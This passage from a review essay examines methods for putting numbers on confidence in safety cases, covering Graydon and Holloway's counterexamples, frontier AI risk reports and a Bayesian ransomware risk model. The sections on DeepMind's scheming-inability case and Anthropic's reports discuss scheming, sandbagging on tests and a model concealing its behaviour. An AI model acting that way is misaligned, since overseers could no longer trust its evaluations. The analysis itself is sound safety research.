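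Barrett and colleagues would add a short text to the rating and perhaps a "sentencing statement", an idea from Bloomfield and Rushby. In a sentencing statement, an evaluator declares that the system satisfies the claim and explains why the evidence is sufficient, which doubts they explored and what evidence could have disproved the claim. The executive then has the evaluator's reasoning to question, as well as a rating. A one-page summary of the case may also help if it accurately reflects the full argument. The developer should define terms such as "unacceptable risk", for example as more than a stated chance of losses above a stated sum.

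Barrett and colleagues also recommend negative framing, in which the developer states the chance of harm rather than the chance of avoiding it, because patients accept a drug more readily when told it has a 90% chance of causing no side effects than when told it has a 10% chance of causing them. But choosing the more alarming version also steers the listener, and giving both "95% confidence" and "5% doubt" would take only a few more words. They want developers to test such displays in randomised trials with the intended audience and to keep the designers out of the feedback rounds, though their own diagram is still a proposal.

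A clear display can also mislead readers who misunderstand what kind of number it shows. Diemert warns that people take a confidence of 0.96 to mean that the system will fail four times in a hundred. He has seen accomplished engineers do this, and he first read it that way himself. The mistake is less likely if one sentence states both the claim and the confidence, such as "we are 96% confident that the yearly chance of catastrophic harm is below 1 in 10,000".

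### False precision and vague words

Critics of quantification object that a number looks more exact than the judgements behind it. Diemert gives the example of 0.826374, which a reader may find more credible than 0.8 although both come from the same rough opinions. Even when figures are rounded, assessors have no established way to decide whether a rise in confidence from 0.87 to 0.89 after further work is meaningful.

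People can interpret the same verbal label differently, as officials did with "fair chance" before the Bay of Pigs invasion. Bloomfield and Rushby contrast that example with the Challenger disaster, where managers relied on numerical risk estimates while engineers worried about the seals.

Two anecdotes cannot establish which failure is more common, but they suggest different remedies. A number or a range would have exposed the ambiguity of "fair chance". Replacing Challenger's risk estimates with "low risk" would not have helped, because the managers needed to consider the specific concern about the seals. In a safety case, that concern would be a defeater, and the decision-maker should see it described in words, whatever the calculated confidence.

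Some methods convert verbal ratings to numbers, and so have the faults of both. Cyra and Górski's software, for example, converts "with high confidence" to 3/5 before calculating, and few readers would guess that number from the label. Anyone who uses verbal ratings should publish the numbers behind them.

A report on the shutdown argument could give the probability, its range and the main reason for doubt together. The chance that all seven leaves hold is 0.17 if they are independent and between 0 and 0.6 if their relationship is unknown. The least certain leaf is the evidence that monitoring detects attacks within a day. An executive who distrusts the 0.17 could still ask for better evidence about the monitoring.

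## Do any of these methods give trustworthy numbers?

A reader can understand a confidence figure and still be misled, because the method behind it may not work. In a 2016 report, also published in *Safety Science* in 2017, Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA's Langley Research Center found little evidence that any of twelve proposed techniques would give trustworthy results in the hands of practising safety engineers. For nine of the twelve, they constructed an example with an implausible result. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that their own method avoids these failures, but their reply depends mostly on a check made before any calculation.

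### Twelve techniques and nine counterexamples

Graydon and Holloway used web searches, publication alerts and chains of references to find fifteen papers proposing twelve techniques. Most of the papers presented their technique as a way to help decide whether a system is safe enough to use, but few explained how much confidence would be enough.

The researchers first tried to reproduce each paper's worked example to check that they had understood the technique. They then altered the example but kept its weights and combination rules wherever possible, so that strange results couldn't be blamed on badly chosen settings. One implausible result is enough to show that a technique can fail, but the single plausible example that many of the papers offered as support cannot show that it is reliable.

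| Basis of the technique | Techniques | With a counterexample | Why the others had none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian networks | 5 | 3 | One paper had no reproducible example, and the variables in Hobbs and Lloyd's example were unclear |
| Dempster-Shafer theory and its relatives | 6 | 5 | Guiochet and colleagues gave no reproducible example |
| Weighted average | 1 | 1 | |

The three techniques without a counterexample therefore did not pass a test. The study also does not show how often the other nine go wrong, because Graydon and Holloway deliberately chose extreme cases. They accept that a technique might do well on ordinary arguments, but think only experiments or historical studies could show this. They dispute only these uses of the underlying theories of probability, not the theories themselves.

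### One weak claim among many strong ones

Six of the techniques let strong evidence for some claims hide missing or contrary evidence for another. To show this for the method of Ayoub and colleagues, Graydon and Holloway extended its example to 21 hazards. Formal verification gave a sufficiency of 0.8 for each of twenty hazards, and other evidence gave 0.815 for the last, so the average was 0.801. They then supposed that engineers had entered the wrong premises into the theorem prover for one hazard, which made that proof worthless, and cut its sufficiency to 0.05. The average became

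(19 × 0.80 + 0.05 + 0.815) / 21 = 0.765.

Ayoub and colleagues rejected an argument whose uncertainty was very high relative to its sufficiency. This argument is still acceptable by that informal test, even though the developer has almost no valid evidence about one of the hazards.

Dempster's rule can also hide a weak claim. Zeng, Lu and Zhong used a weighted version of it on an argument with four software safety requirements. When Graydon and Holloway changed one requirement from very high to very low confidence, the mass on "very high" confidence in the top claim fell only from 0.988 to 0.973.

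Bloomfield and Rushby discuss a general version with nineteen strong subclaims and one very weak one. They concede that most methods, including their own, are not very sensitive to one subclaim among many. The next table uses invented values for such a case.

| Rule | All twenty at 95% | Nineteen at 95%, one at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight average | 0.95 | 0.905 |
| Product rule | 0.36 | 0.02 |
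| Sum of doubts | 0 | 0 |
| Highest possible value if all twenty are necessary | 0.95 | 0.05 |

The average barely changes. The product falls sharply, but it was already low when nothing was wrong. Graydon and Holloway found this second fault in Cyra and Górski's method, which multiplies beliefs when every claim is necessary. Graydon and Holloway assumed certainty that the developer had dealt with four of twenty hazards, very high confidence about thirteen and high confidence about the other three. The method gave "very low confidence" that the system was safe. It gave the same rating when there was almost no evidence about one hazard and certainty about the other nineteen.

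Bloomfield and Rushby answer that an assessor using Assurance 2.0 would never reach the calculation, because a subclaim at 5% would fail the soundness check. This is a good answer when somebody has noticed the weakness, but the protection comes entirely from the check. Their formula for separate parts is, as they acknowledge, the one used in Yamamoto's weighted-average technique, which is one of the nine techniques with a counterexample.

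A subclaim can also pass the check with only moderate support. Bloomfield and Rushby expect the probabilities to expose such cases. But if the weak subclaim in the table were at 70% instead of 5%, the average would be 0.9375, hardly different from 0.95, so a reviewer would find the problem much faster by reading the list of inputs.

### Splitting one claim into ten

The number of hazards in a safety case depends partly on how its author describes them. One engineer may list "loss of braking" as a single hazard, while another lists it separately for ten operating conditions. If the system and the evidence are the same, this choice should not change confidence in safety much.

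Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate the problem with two subclaims at 95% and 50%, which average 72.5%. If ten smaller subclaims, each at 95%, replace the stronger one, the average becomes

(10 × 0.95 + 0.50) / 11 = 0.909.

Graydon and Holloway had made the same point with the 21-hazard example, but they made an arithmetic error. They merged nineteen of the hazards into one, leaving three, and reported that sufficiency fell from 0.765 to 0.079, which made an acceptable argument unacceptable. They had divided the total for three hazards by 21. The correct average is 0.555, with an uncertainty of only 0.075, so merging the hazards lowers the score but the argument still passes the informal test. In their similar example for Yamamoto's technique, which is correct, merging nine hazards into one lowers the score from 1.85 to 1.25 on a scale from −2 to 2.

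Bloomfield and Rushby call the example contrived. They say authors normally divide a claim along natural lines, and that confidence in the smaller subclaims would change accordingly. If a developer divided one test campaign into ten, for instance, each part would justify less confidence than the whole. But for the average to stay at 72.5%, confidence in each part would have to fall from 95% to about 75%, and nothing ensures that it would.

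Their example also divides the evidence, while the criticism is about dividing the claim. Someone who is 95% confident that ten hazards are all under control must be at least 95% confident about each one, because all ten can be under control only if each one is. The equal-weight average would then be at least 90.9%, as the critics feared.

The weights in Bloomfield and Rushby's own method provide a better answer. If a weight represents a part's share of the total concern, the ten smaller subclaims have to divide the original half between them:

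10 × 0.05 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.50 = 0.725.

The number of parts no longer matters, so an assessor should use equal weights only after judging the parts equally important. But even 72.5% is too high if the parent claim is that every hazard is under control.

### A network that hardly reacts

Zhao, Zhang, Lu and Zeng apply one standard Bayesian network to each step of an argument. Their example is an argument that a system is safe because its developer has eliminated hazards A and B. One variable represents whether the list of hazards is complete, which should matter a great deal. Graydon and Holloway changed the confidence in that variable and kept everything else the same.

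| Confidence that the hazard list is complete | Published result for "the system is safe" | Recalculated from the printed inputs | Bloomfield and Rushby's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 89.996% | 90.0% | 89.9% |
| 85% | 89.460% | 87.7% | 76.5% |
| 0.1% | 86.404% | 74.7% | 0.09% |

The published results require a 20% probability that someone could obtain the missing hazard information, but the printed input is 85%. With the printed value, the network's output changes more, but an assessor who was almost sure the hazard list was incomplete would still be 74.7% confident in the system's safety. Bloomfield and Rushby quote the lowest input as 0.01% instead of 0.1%, which does not affect the argument.

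A single conditional probability table causes the problem. The table gives at least a 0.8 chance that the premises are adequate even when the list is incomplete, so confidence in the top claim cannot fall below 0.9 × 0.8 = 72%. Zhao and colleagues themselves called this table "very arbitrary". The example is therefore weak evidence against Bayesian networks in general but stronger evidence against using one standard network for every argument, which is also Bloomfield and Rushby's conclusion.

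Their own rule multiplies the 90% confidence in the subclaims by confidence in the sideclaim that the hazard list is complete. They consider the results appropriate, and add that the soundness check would have rejected a sideclaim with almost no support. The result does fall as confidence in the sideclaim falls, but the rule assumes that a system with an incomplete list has no chance of being safe. If such a system had a 45% chance, because the missing hazards were often minor, the answer in the last row should be about 45%. An assessor would need to know how systems with incomplete hazard lists have performed to choose between 75%, 45% and 0.09%.

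Another counterexample, which involves no weak claim, concerns the manual of SERENE, a project on safety evaluation with Bayesian networks. The manual's network derives safety from two separate variables, the frequency and the severity of failures. Graydon and Holloway describe two systems with the same four failure rates and the same four severities. In one system the most severe failure is among the rarest, while in the other it is the most frequent, which makes the expected harm about a million times greater. The network gives both systems the same result because it does not record which severity belongs to which rate. Checking the inputs one by one would not reveal this error, since each input is correct. Bloomfield and Rushby set the SERENE method aside because it does not start from a separate safety argument.

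### When the soundness check misses something

In the theorem-prover example, the assessor knew that the proof was worthless and lowered its score. If nobody had noticed the wrong premises, the score would have stayed at 0.8, the argument could have passed the soundness check, and the final figure would have been 0.801, the same as for a good proof. No combination rule can correct for this, because an unnoticed error doesn't change the inputs. The calculation is also not an independent safeguard if the people who judged a claim true supply its probability from the same evidence.

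There are good reasons to expect safety teams to miss problems. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) cites research showing that it is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a safety case free of confirmation bias. The company with the uncalibrated test equipment discovered the problem only after issuing its safety case. The defeater search that one of Diemert's interviewees described found many problems that the team had missed. That result favours Assurance 2.0, which requires such a search, but it also suggests that an ordinary review can miss a lot.

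More formal logic may not help. Graydon, in *Formal Assurance Arguments*, doubts that formalising an argument improves it enough to justify the cost, and warns that fewer people may be able to read the formal version. Assurance 2.0 reduces this risk by keeping its claims in ordinary language, but reviewers then have to judge whether the subclaims, as worded, guarantee the parent claim.

The check's miss rate limits how confident an assessor should be in a case that passes. Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of the safety cases submitted for review contain an error that makes the top claim false, and that the check catches 80% of these and never rejects a good case. Of every 100 cases, 92 pass, and 2 of those are wrong. Confidence in a case that passes should then be at most 97.8%, even if the calculation gives 99.9%. If the check caught only half of the errors, the limit would be 94.7%.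 Bloomfield and Rushby justify the check by its logic rather than by trials, so an assessor has no measured miss rate to use.

Barrett and colleagues say that another reason to trust the numbers in Assurance 2.0 is that the calculation is conservative. The product rule and the sum of doubts were conservative when all the supports were necessary. The formulas that have since replaced them are not conservative in general, and can give more confidence than the weakest subclaim has. The March 2026 version of their report still states that the method "is not susceptible to the counterexamples", but this holds only when the assessors find the weak claim first.

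### Evidence from students and experts

Only two of the twelve techniques came with a study involving human participants. Cyra and Górski recruited 31 final-year master's students in information technology, gave them a two-hour lecture on the method, and divided them into three groups, each working on one type of argument step. Each student received five simple arguments whose premises or lines of argument were already rated, and rated how strongly each argument supported its conclusion.

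Graydon and Holloway report that Cyra and Górski measured differences in steps on their verbal scales, using a root-mean-square average, which gives large differences extra weight. When students rated the same conclusion twice, their answers differed by 0.62 to 1.03 steps, depending on the type of argument and the scale. The method's answers differed from the students' by 0.66 to 1.10 steps, so the method disagreed with a student about as much as students disagreed with themselves.

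This is encouraging, but Cyra and Górski used the same answers to fit the functions that convert words into numbers. A method usually matches the data it was fitted to better than new data. They could have fitted the functions to some of the answers and tested them on the rest, but they do not report doing so in the papers.

The comparison also treats the students' opinions as the correct answers. If people commonly misjudge such arguments, a method that closely matches their opinions will repeat their mistakes. The errors are also too large for safety work. One step on the confidence scale is nominally 0.2, so a difference of 1.10 steps is about 22 percentage points, while each leaf of the shutdown argument needed 99.3%.

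The other study was a survey about a technique that uses evidential reasoning, a relative of Dempster-Shafer theory, to combine answers to checklist questions on matters such as the independence and competence of the people who produced the evidence. *An Evidential Reasoning Approach for Assessing Confidence in Safety Evidence* (Nair, Walkinshaw and colleagues, 2014) reports a first round with nine participants. The researchers invited safety experts they knew, asked them to pass the invitation on, and advertised on LinkedIn. The participants saw a presentation and a video of the software, then filled in a questionnaire. Six of the nine agreed that the approach would lead to more accurate assessments.

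The 2015 version of the study had 21 participants. Four strongly agreed that assessments would become more accurate, nine agreed, and eight neither agreed nor disagreed. Nobody checked any assessments for accuracy. The questionnaire followed a standard model in which people's adoption of a technology depends on how useful and easy to use they expect it to be. Graydon and Holloway add that survey participants often try to give the answers they think the researchers want.

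The technique's worked example shows why a favourable impression is not enough. For trust in a hazard log, the final belief was 9.9% on "medium", 45.2% on "high" and 28.1% on "very high". Nair and colleagues sorted the five belief values by size, took the middle one, 9.9%, and reported "medium" confidence. The median is usually the level at which half of the assigned belief has accumulated, which here is "high".

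The checklist can also mislead. One question is whether there is information about the staff's competence. Graydon and Holloway imagine two engineers with a long record of incompetence who work independently and have attended the required training. An assessor could truthfully answer "absolutely" to every question and conclude that the hazard log is highly trustworthy.

Other authors relied on the mathematics of their method. Nair and colleagues point out that evidential reasoning has sensible properties, such as giving the conclusion the same grade as the premises when all the premises share one. But Graydon and Holloway show that two different rules, taking the weaker of two assessments and taking their average, satisfy the listed properties and can still give different answers.

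In later work, *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases* compares how much effort the methods take, not how accurate they are. Barrett and colleagues checked their panel of language models against real events, which tests a way of obtaining inputs but not of combining them.

Hafver and colleagues mark claims as true, false or uncertain instead of giving them probabilities. They wrote in 2025 that they had not yet tested or validated their method on real-world cases. Under their rule, a single uncertain claim makes the top claim uncertain, so many strong claims cannot obscure a weak one. The drawback is that a case with one small gap gets the same result as a case with twenty large ones.

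### Why outcomes say so little

It is hard to test whether systems with high confidence turn out to be safer, because a safety case usually concerns one system and a failure that should almost never happen. Weather forecasters can test their forecasts because they make one every day and soon learn whether it was right.

The invented assessor described earlier was 95% confident that the yearly chance of catastrophic harm was below 1 in 10,000, and thought it would otherwise be 1 in 100. If the system then runs for ten years without a catastrophe, the assessor's confidence should rise, by Bayes' theorem, to only about 95.5%, because the chance of such a record is about 99.9% if the yearly risk is 1 in 10,000 and still 90.4% if it is 1 in 100. The record is even weaker evidence about whether 95% was the right figure to begin with.

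Pooling many systems would help if researchers could find out which claims were false. Suppose they had 100 independent claims, each rated 99% likely to be true. If the ratings were right, four or more claims would turn out false in only about 2% of such studies. If each claim were actually 95% likely to be true, this would happen in about 74% of them. A hundred claims are therefore enough for a reasonable test, but the absence of a catastrophe does not establish that any of the claims was true.

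Graydon and Holloway point out that safety cases are generally confidential and accidents rare, so even compiling the historical record would be difficult. The record would also be selective, because developers tend to improve or withhold systems that get low confidence figures, so later performance does not test those figures. Systems also change after release, and a confidence figure for one version may not apply to the next.

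Researchers could make more progress with claims lower in the argument. An unannounced exercise can show within a day whether monitoring detects a simulated attack, and a more thorough analysis can show whether a program contained unreachable code. Assessors could predict many such results and quickly learn whether they were right. They might still be much worse at judging novel attacks or how executives would behave in a crisis, so good results on the easier claims might not carry over.

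### What a controlled comparison would need

Graydon and Holloway suggest testing three things: whether different people who apply a method to the same argument get similar results, whether different but acceptable arguments about the same system give similar results, and whether higher confidence goes with fewer accidents and incidents. Repeatability alone proves little, since a method that always reported "medium" would be repeatable.

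Researchers could compare arithmetic, Bayesian networks and Dempster-Shafer theory by planting faults in systems, so that they knew which claims were false. They would give every assessor the same evidence, assign the methods at random, and include a group that gave an overall judgement without any calculation. Without that group, the study could show which method was best but not whether any was better than careful reading. The assessors would need proper training, and the systems must not have been used to choose the weights.

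The researchers would also have to separate the effect of the inputs from the effect of the rule. They could collect one set of judgements about the leaves and run it through every method, so that any differences in the results would come from the calculation. They could then have other assessors build their own models from scratch, which would show whether real users choose suitable rules, remember shared causes and fill in the tables sensibly.

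One suitable measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated confidence and the truth, where a true claim counts as 1 and a false one as 0. A confidence of 0.9 scores 0.01 if the claim is true and 0.81 if it is false. A lower average is better, and always answering 0.5 gives 0.25. Dempster-Shafer theory gives a range, so the researchers would have to decide beforehand how to turn that range into one number or into a decision to accept or reject the claim.

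Such a study would require 400 assessments if it used twenty full-sized safety cases, four groups, and five assessors for each method and case. These would take about 6,400 hours, or more than three years of one person's full-time work, based on the time estimates in *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases* and the arithmetic figures derived from them. Fragments of safety cases would take less time to assess, but would contain fewer of the long-range dependencies that make the choice of method important.

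Researchers can plant only the kinds of fault they have thought of. The study could also test moderate levels of confidence far better than extreme ones. A few hundred claims might show whether about 90% of the claims that a method rates at 90% are true. But the large argument with 256 leaves needed about 99.98% confidence in each leaf, and at that level researchers would have to check 5,000 claims to expect even one to be false.

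## What do AI developers, reviewers and risk modellers do now?

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published detailed safety arguments for particular models, and outside reviewers have examined those arguments. Both groups state their conclusions in words. Numbers are more common in AI risk modelling, where researchers use Bayesian networks to estimate how much harm attackers might do with AI. A safety case could use these estimates as evidence, but they do not measure confidence in the safety argument itself.

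### Verdicts in words

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), published in October 2025, concluded that the risk of misaligned autonomous actions by Anthropic's models contributing to a later catastrophe was "very low, but not fully negligible". METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, quotes Anthropic's explanation that the models posed no "significant risk" of actions that "contribute significantly" to such an outcome. Neither description specifies whether "very low" means one in a thousand or one in a million.

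Anthropic kept this style in 2026. Its February *Risk Report* (2026) divides the argument about sabotage into numbered claims, which resemble the subclaims of a safety case. In a separate report on Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, Anthropic again rated the overall risk "very low but not negligible". Because the verdict is an overall judgement in words, a reader can't calculate how much a weak claim should change it.

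By August 2026, Anthropic's rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings had risen from "very low" to "low", according to a commentary called *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The new report was 186 pages long (Zvi Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Risk Report*, 2026), but the rating shows only the direction of the change, not its size. The commentary adds that Anthropic rated the risk from automated research and development "low" with noticeably less conviction, because its best tests had become too easy to be informative. Someone who saw only the rating would miss this drop in confidence, because the rating describes only the level of risk.

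An outside reviewer can accept a conclusion without accepting all of the argument for it. In March 2026, METR (2026) agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible, although it considered several subclaims weak without more analysis and experiments. Its confidence rested partly on deployment evidence rather than the subclaims, since it said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without major incidents.

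Those quiet weeks are stronger evidence of safety the more likely an unsafe model would have been to cause a visible incident. Suppose that an assessor starts with 95% confidence that a model is safe, and that a safe model would cause no incidents. The quiet weeks raise that confidence to 97.4% if an unsafe model would have had a 50% chance of causing a visible incident, but only to 95.5% if the chance was 10%, perhaps because the model concealed its behaviour.

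METR was more critical of the February report's section on automated research and development. In May METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. The report's evidence included a survey about use of the model, but METR thought the survey was weak evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, its coarse questions and their framing. METR had also found in earlier research that it was difficult to get calibrated answers to similar questions. A propagation method would have had the same problem, since the survey would have supplied one of its inputs.

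Companies that build products on frontier models could use the developer's safety case for the model as one part of their own, but developers do not currently make these cases available to customers (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*). A customer would have to estimate confidence in the model without seeing the developer's argument that it is safe.

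### Six reviewers and one safety case

Google DeepMind argued in a published safety case that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming (covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend). DeepMind reasoned that a scheming model would need both the stealth of a top human expert and awareness of its own situation, and that Gemini lacked at least one. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) assessed the safety case using Assurance 2.0 in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the review for three months, or about four person-months in total.

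Two of them assessed the tests behind the argument. For each claim, they asked whether the test results would be more likely if the claim were true than if it were false. They considered whether the tests were a reasonable stand-in for the ability in question, whether the model clearly performed poorly on them, and whether performing poorly meant that the model would also lack the ability in real use. They then chose one of five grades: strong confirmation, moderate confirmation, weak confirmation, mixed or neutral, and disconfirmation.

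| Evidence | Claim about the tests | Claim that the deployment argument needs |
|---|---|---|
| Stealth tests | Moderate confirmation that the model does not robustly show top human-level stealth on these tasks | Weak confirmation that it lacks such stealth in deployment |
| Situational-awareness tests | Moderate confirmation that it does not reliably show the particular behaviours tested | Weak confirmation that it lacks basic situational awareness in deployment |

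The grade drops from moderate to weak because the second claim extends the test result to the real world. An assessor who gave each body of evidence a single score could easily have recorded the moderate grade and used it for the second claim.

The reviewers could have expressed these judgements as likelihood ratios, but they chose not to report any in the main text because they thought the necessary probabilities were highly subjective and noted that the pieces of evidence overlapped. Their main disagreements with the case were also about what the tests measured, which precise aggregation would not settle. The five grades describe the strength of the evidence, not the probability that the claims are true. The two reviewers who did the weighing found the process valuable because it made them examine the evidence from several angles, but they said the outputs were "not directly useful". They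 recommend the process to other reviewers who have time for it.

The team did not assess overall confidence in this real case, although two of its members had worked with confidence formulas. Robin Bloomfield helped to devise Assurance 2.0 and its formulas, and Stephen Barrett led the earlier study that applied two of them to the shutdown argument. The team had found gaps in the logic and unresolved defeaters, and it considers confidence figures most useful once those are dealt with. Google DeepMind had not provided a confidence assessment either. It had listed defeaters and said the case would nevertheless hold in the near future, but it did not quantify the remaining risks or explain why they were acceptable.

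The argument's structure would also have made any figure sensitive to dependence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an assessor has 0.8 confidence that the model lacks stealth, 0.7 that it lacks situational awareness, and 0.9 in the sideclaim that severe harm requires both. The product of doubts gives

(1 − 0.2 × 0.3) × 0.9 = 0.85.

The reviewers objected that the case had not ruled out sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on tests. Sandbagging could invalidate both sets of tests at once. If the two doubts overlapped completely, the result would be 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

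Barrett and Bloomfield's team recommend that reviewers ask the developer for its confidence in the top claim, or at least for the parts of the case it considers weakest. Reviewers should list the weak points themselves first, so that the developer's answer does not influence them. The team's own review took roughly 600 hours, whereas Diemert and Weber's model allowed 13 to 26 hours to assess a typical safety case. The team did much more than assign confidence, including mapping routes to harm and writing counter-arguments, but their work suggests that five minutes is far too little for a contested leaf.

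The reviewers could not tell whether Google DeepMind had used the safety case in deciding to deploy Gemini 2.5 Pro or had meant it as exploratory research. They judged it by the standards for a deployment decision.

### Departures from established safety practice

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue that frontier AI safety cases leave out much of the established method they are named after. In aviation or nuclear power, engineers develop the safety case from the start of a project and maintain it until the system is retired. Much of the AI literature instead describes a case that a developer assembles around deployment, mainly from tests of the finished model. Feakins and colleagues compare this to justifying an aircraft's safety solely on the grounds that it did not crash in testing. Aviation also relies on tests, but much of the confidence comes from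 design decisions that reduced the chance of failure.

This affects confidence because tests of a finished model mostly show that evaluators failed to find a problem. If the tests share a weakness, adding more of them helps little. Records of how the developer chose training data, looked for hazards and responded to them would be a different kind of evidence. They might fail for different reasons from the tests, which an assessor needs before treating the two as independent.

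Feakins and colleagues also criticise the cyber template of Goemans and colleagues for supporting a claim directly with evidence, without an argument connecting the two. An assessor then has no stated inference to question and nowhere to record doubt about it. A propagation rule would give the claim the same confidence the assessor had in the evidence.

They do not think numbers would solve these problems. The vast majority of the analyses they surveyed are qualitative, which they consider legitimate. They expect many quantitative methods from safety engineering to work poorly for frontier AI. They put more weight on residual risk, the risk that remains after all the safeguards, which a named risk owner should document and decide whether to accept. Without this kind of risk management, a safety case can become "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that confirms a decision already made.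 Adding a confidence figure could make such a document look more rigorous without making the system safer.

Their argument also weakens a common reason advocates give for trusting frontier AI safety cases, which is the method's long use in other industries. That experience offers little support if developers leave out the practices those industries relied on.

### A Bayesian network for ransomware

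Risk modellers start from a possible harm and work out how it could happen. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out six steps: choose scenarios, break each one into measurable factors, estimate the risk without AI, choose indicators of AI ability, estimate how AI changes each factor, and combine the results. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to nine kinds of cyberattack. The clearest example is ransomware against small companies, because only in that case did a panel of human experts estimate the effect of AI.

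The attackers in this scenario are at the third of five capability levels. They break in through software exposed to the internet, encrypt the company's data and threaten to publish it. The expected annual loss is the product of four factors, shown here with invented values.

| Factor | Without AI | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of criminal groups | 20 | 25 | 1.25 |
| Attempts per group each year | 50 | 60 | 1.2 |
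| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 4% | 6% | 1.5 |
| Loss per successful attack | $200,000 | $220,000 | 1.1 |
| **Expected annual loss** | **$8 million** | **$19.8 million** | **2.48** |

Because the factors are multiplied together, modest changes in them can produce a large change in the result. The researchers measure each factor's contribution by comparing the logarithms of the ratios. Here the chance of success rises by a factor of 1.5 and the result by a factor of 2.48. Since log 1.5 is about 45% of log 2.48, the chance of success accounts for about 45% of the increase.

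The chance that an attack succeeds is itself the product of the probabilities of success at each step. The researchers divide the attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics, and assume that the attacker must succeed at every step included. They base the figures for attacks without AI on past incidents, threat reports and an expert's review. To test such reviews, Murray and colleagues secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities they gave one expert, who objected to all three.

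The figures with AI depend on two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench, each with 40 hacking tasks. In the Bayesian network, arrows run from a benchmark score to the factors it affects, so several factors can change together as AI improves. Experts estimated these effects by answering questions of the form "If this is the hardest task an AI system can do, what is the chance that attackers using it would succeed at this step?" The model has ten factors and uses five tasks from each benchmark, so each expert had to make about 50 estimates. Each estimate included a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the expert's confidence that the truth lay between them. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. The nine gave one set of estimates, discussed them in a workshop and then gave another.

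Software fits a probability distribution to each of the experts' answers. It then picks an expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's distributions and multiplies the values, repeating this many times. The output is a range of estimates of the expected annual loss in dollars from attackers without AI, attackers with the best AI systems of late 2025, and attackers with a system that can do all the benchmark tasks.

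Five simulated experts, all versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with different assigned backgrounds, answered the same questions. Their probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. Multiplying the estimates together widened the gap, and the human panel's estimate of the increase in risk was in places more than ten times the simulated one. The other eight models use simulated estimates, which one human expert checked for implausible values.

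In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI systems of late 2025 increased the expected loss. It fell in the other two, partly because the simulated experts thought AI tools would get in the attackers' way, but also because of how they expressed uncertainty. For quantities, the average of the fitted distribution is

mean = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6.

Suppose the figure without AI is most likely 10 but could be anywhere from 1 to 100, which gives a mean of 23.5. If a simulated expert then says 12, with a range from 5 to 20, the mean is 12.2. The best guess has risen, but the calculated risk has almost halved because the top of the range has dropped from 100 to 20. Murray and colleagues identified this effect themselves and advise against using their exact numbers for decisions at this stage.

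### Dependence between the steps of an attack

Multiplying the separate probabilities of things that tend to occur together understates the chance that they all occur. In a safety argument, this error is cautious because it understates the support for the safety claim. In a model of an attack, it understates the chance that every step succeeds, so the system looks safer than it is.

The researchers try to avoid this by asking for the probability of each step given success at the previous one. They say that this is equivalent to conditioning on all the earlier steps, but that is true only if success at the steps before the previous one gives no further information about the next. Suppose that half of all attackers are skilled and succeed at each of three steps with probability 0.9, while the others succeed at each with probability 0.1. The true chance of completing the attack is 0.365. Treating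 the steps as independent gives 0.125, and conditioning only on the previous step gives 0.336. Conditioning on the previous step therefore removes most of the error in this example, but the remaining gap grows with the number of steps. Experts would avoid this error if they imagined an attacker who had completed every earlier step.

Murray and colleagues considered Dempster-Shafer theory and related methods. They liked how these methods represent ignorance but chose Bayesian networks, partly because the alternatives can take a lot of computation. Computation is a small concern for a true-or-false claim, but many variables in their model are quantities, such as losses in dollars. Their networks leave out some dependencies that Bayesian networks can represent. For example, a higher chance of success does not attract more attackers in the model, although the researchers expect it might in reality.

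### How a risk estimate could enter a safety case

The ransomware network estimates losses, not the probability that a safety argument is correct. The spread in its output reflects the experts' uncertainty about the factors, but not the possibility that the model omits an important kind of attack or that the benchmarks are poor indicators of what criminals can do.

Murray and colleagues suggest using risk models as evidence in a safety case, for instance to support a claim that the developer has identified and estimated all the key hazards. A risk model could also support a claim that expected annual losses from a certain kind of attack stay below a stated amount. Suppose that 95% of the simulated results are below that amount, and that the assessor is 80% confident in a sideclaim that the model is adequate. Confidence in the claim is then at least 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.76, whereas reporting 95%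 would assume that the model is certain to be adequate.

Coverage is a harder problem. The methodology's categories of attacker, target and method give 560 combinations, but the researchers modelled nine scenarios. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) warn in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, a report on a workshop of 22 experts, that many current approaches may in effect give lower bounds on risk because they cover only part of what could go wrong. A safety case needs an upper bound, so a low total from nine scenarios can't establish that overall risk is low. A high estimate for even one scenario could still defeat a claim of safety.

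### Thresholds and the limits of larger networks

A claim that risk is acceptable needs a definition of "acceptable". *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) compared the cyber thresholds in developers' safety frameworks and found that they generally lack explicit probabilities. Many depend on words such as "meaningful" or "significant", and some do not state a baseline for comparison. A few contain quantities, such as the tenfold fall in the cost of certain attacks that Magic, an AI company, refers to. Without a clear threshold, two assessors who both report 90% confidence that risk is acceptable may be assessing different claims.

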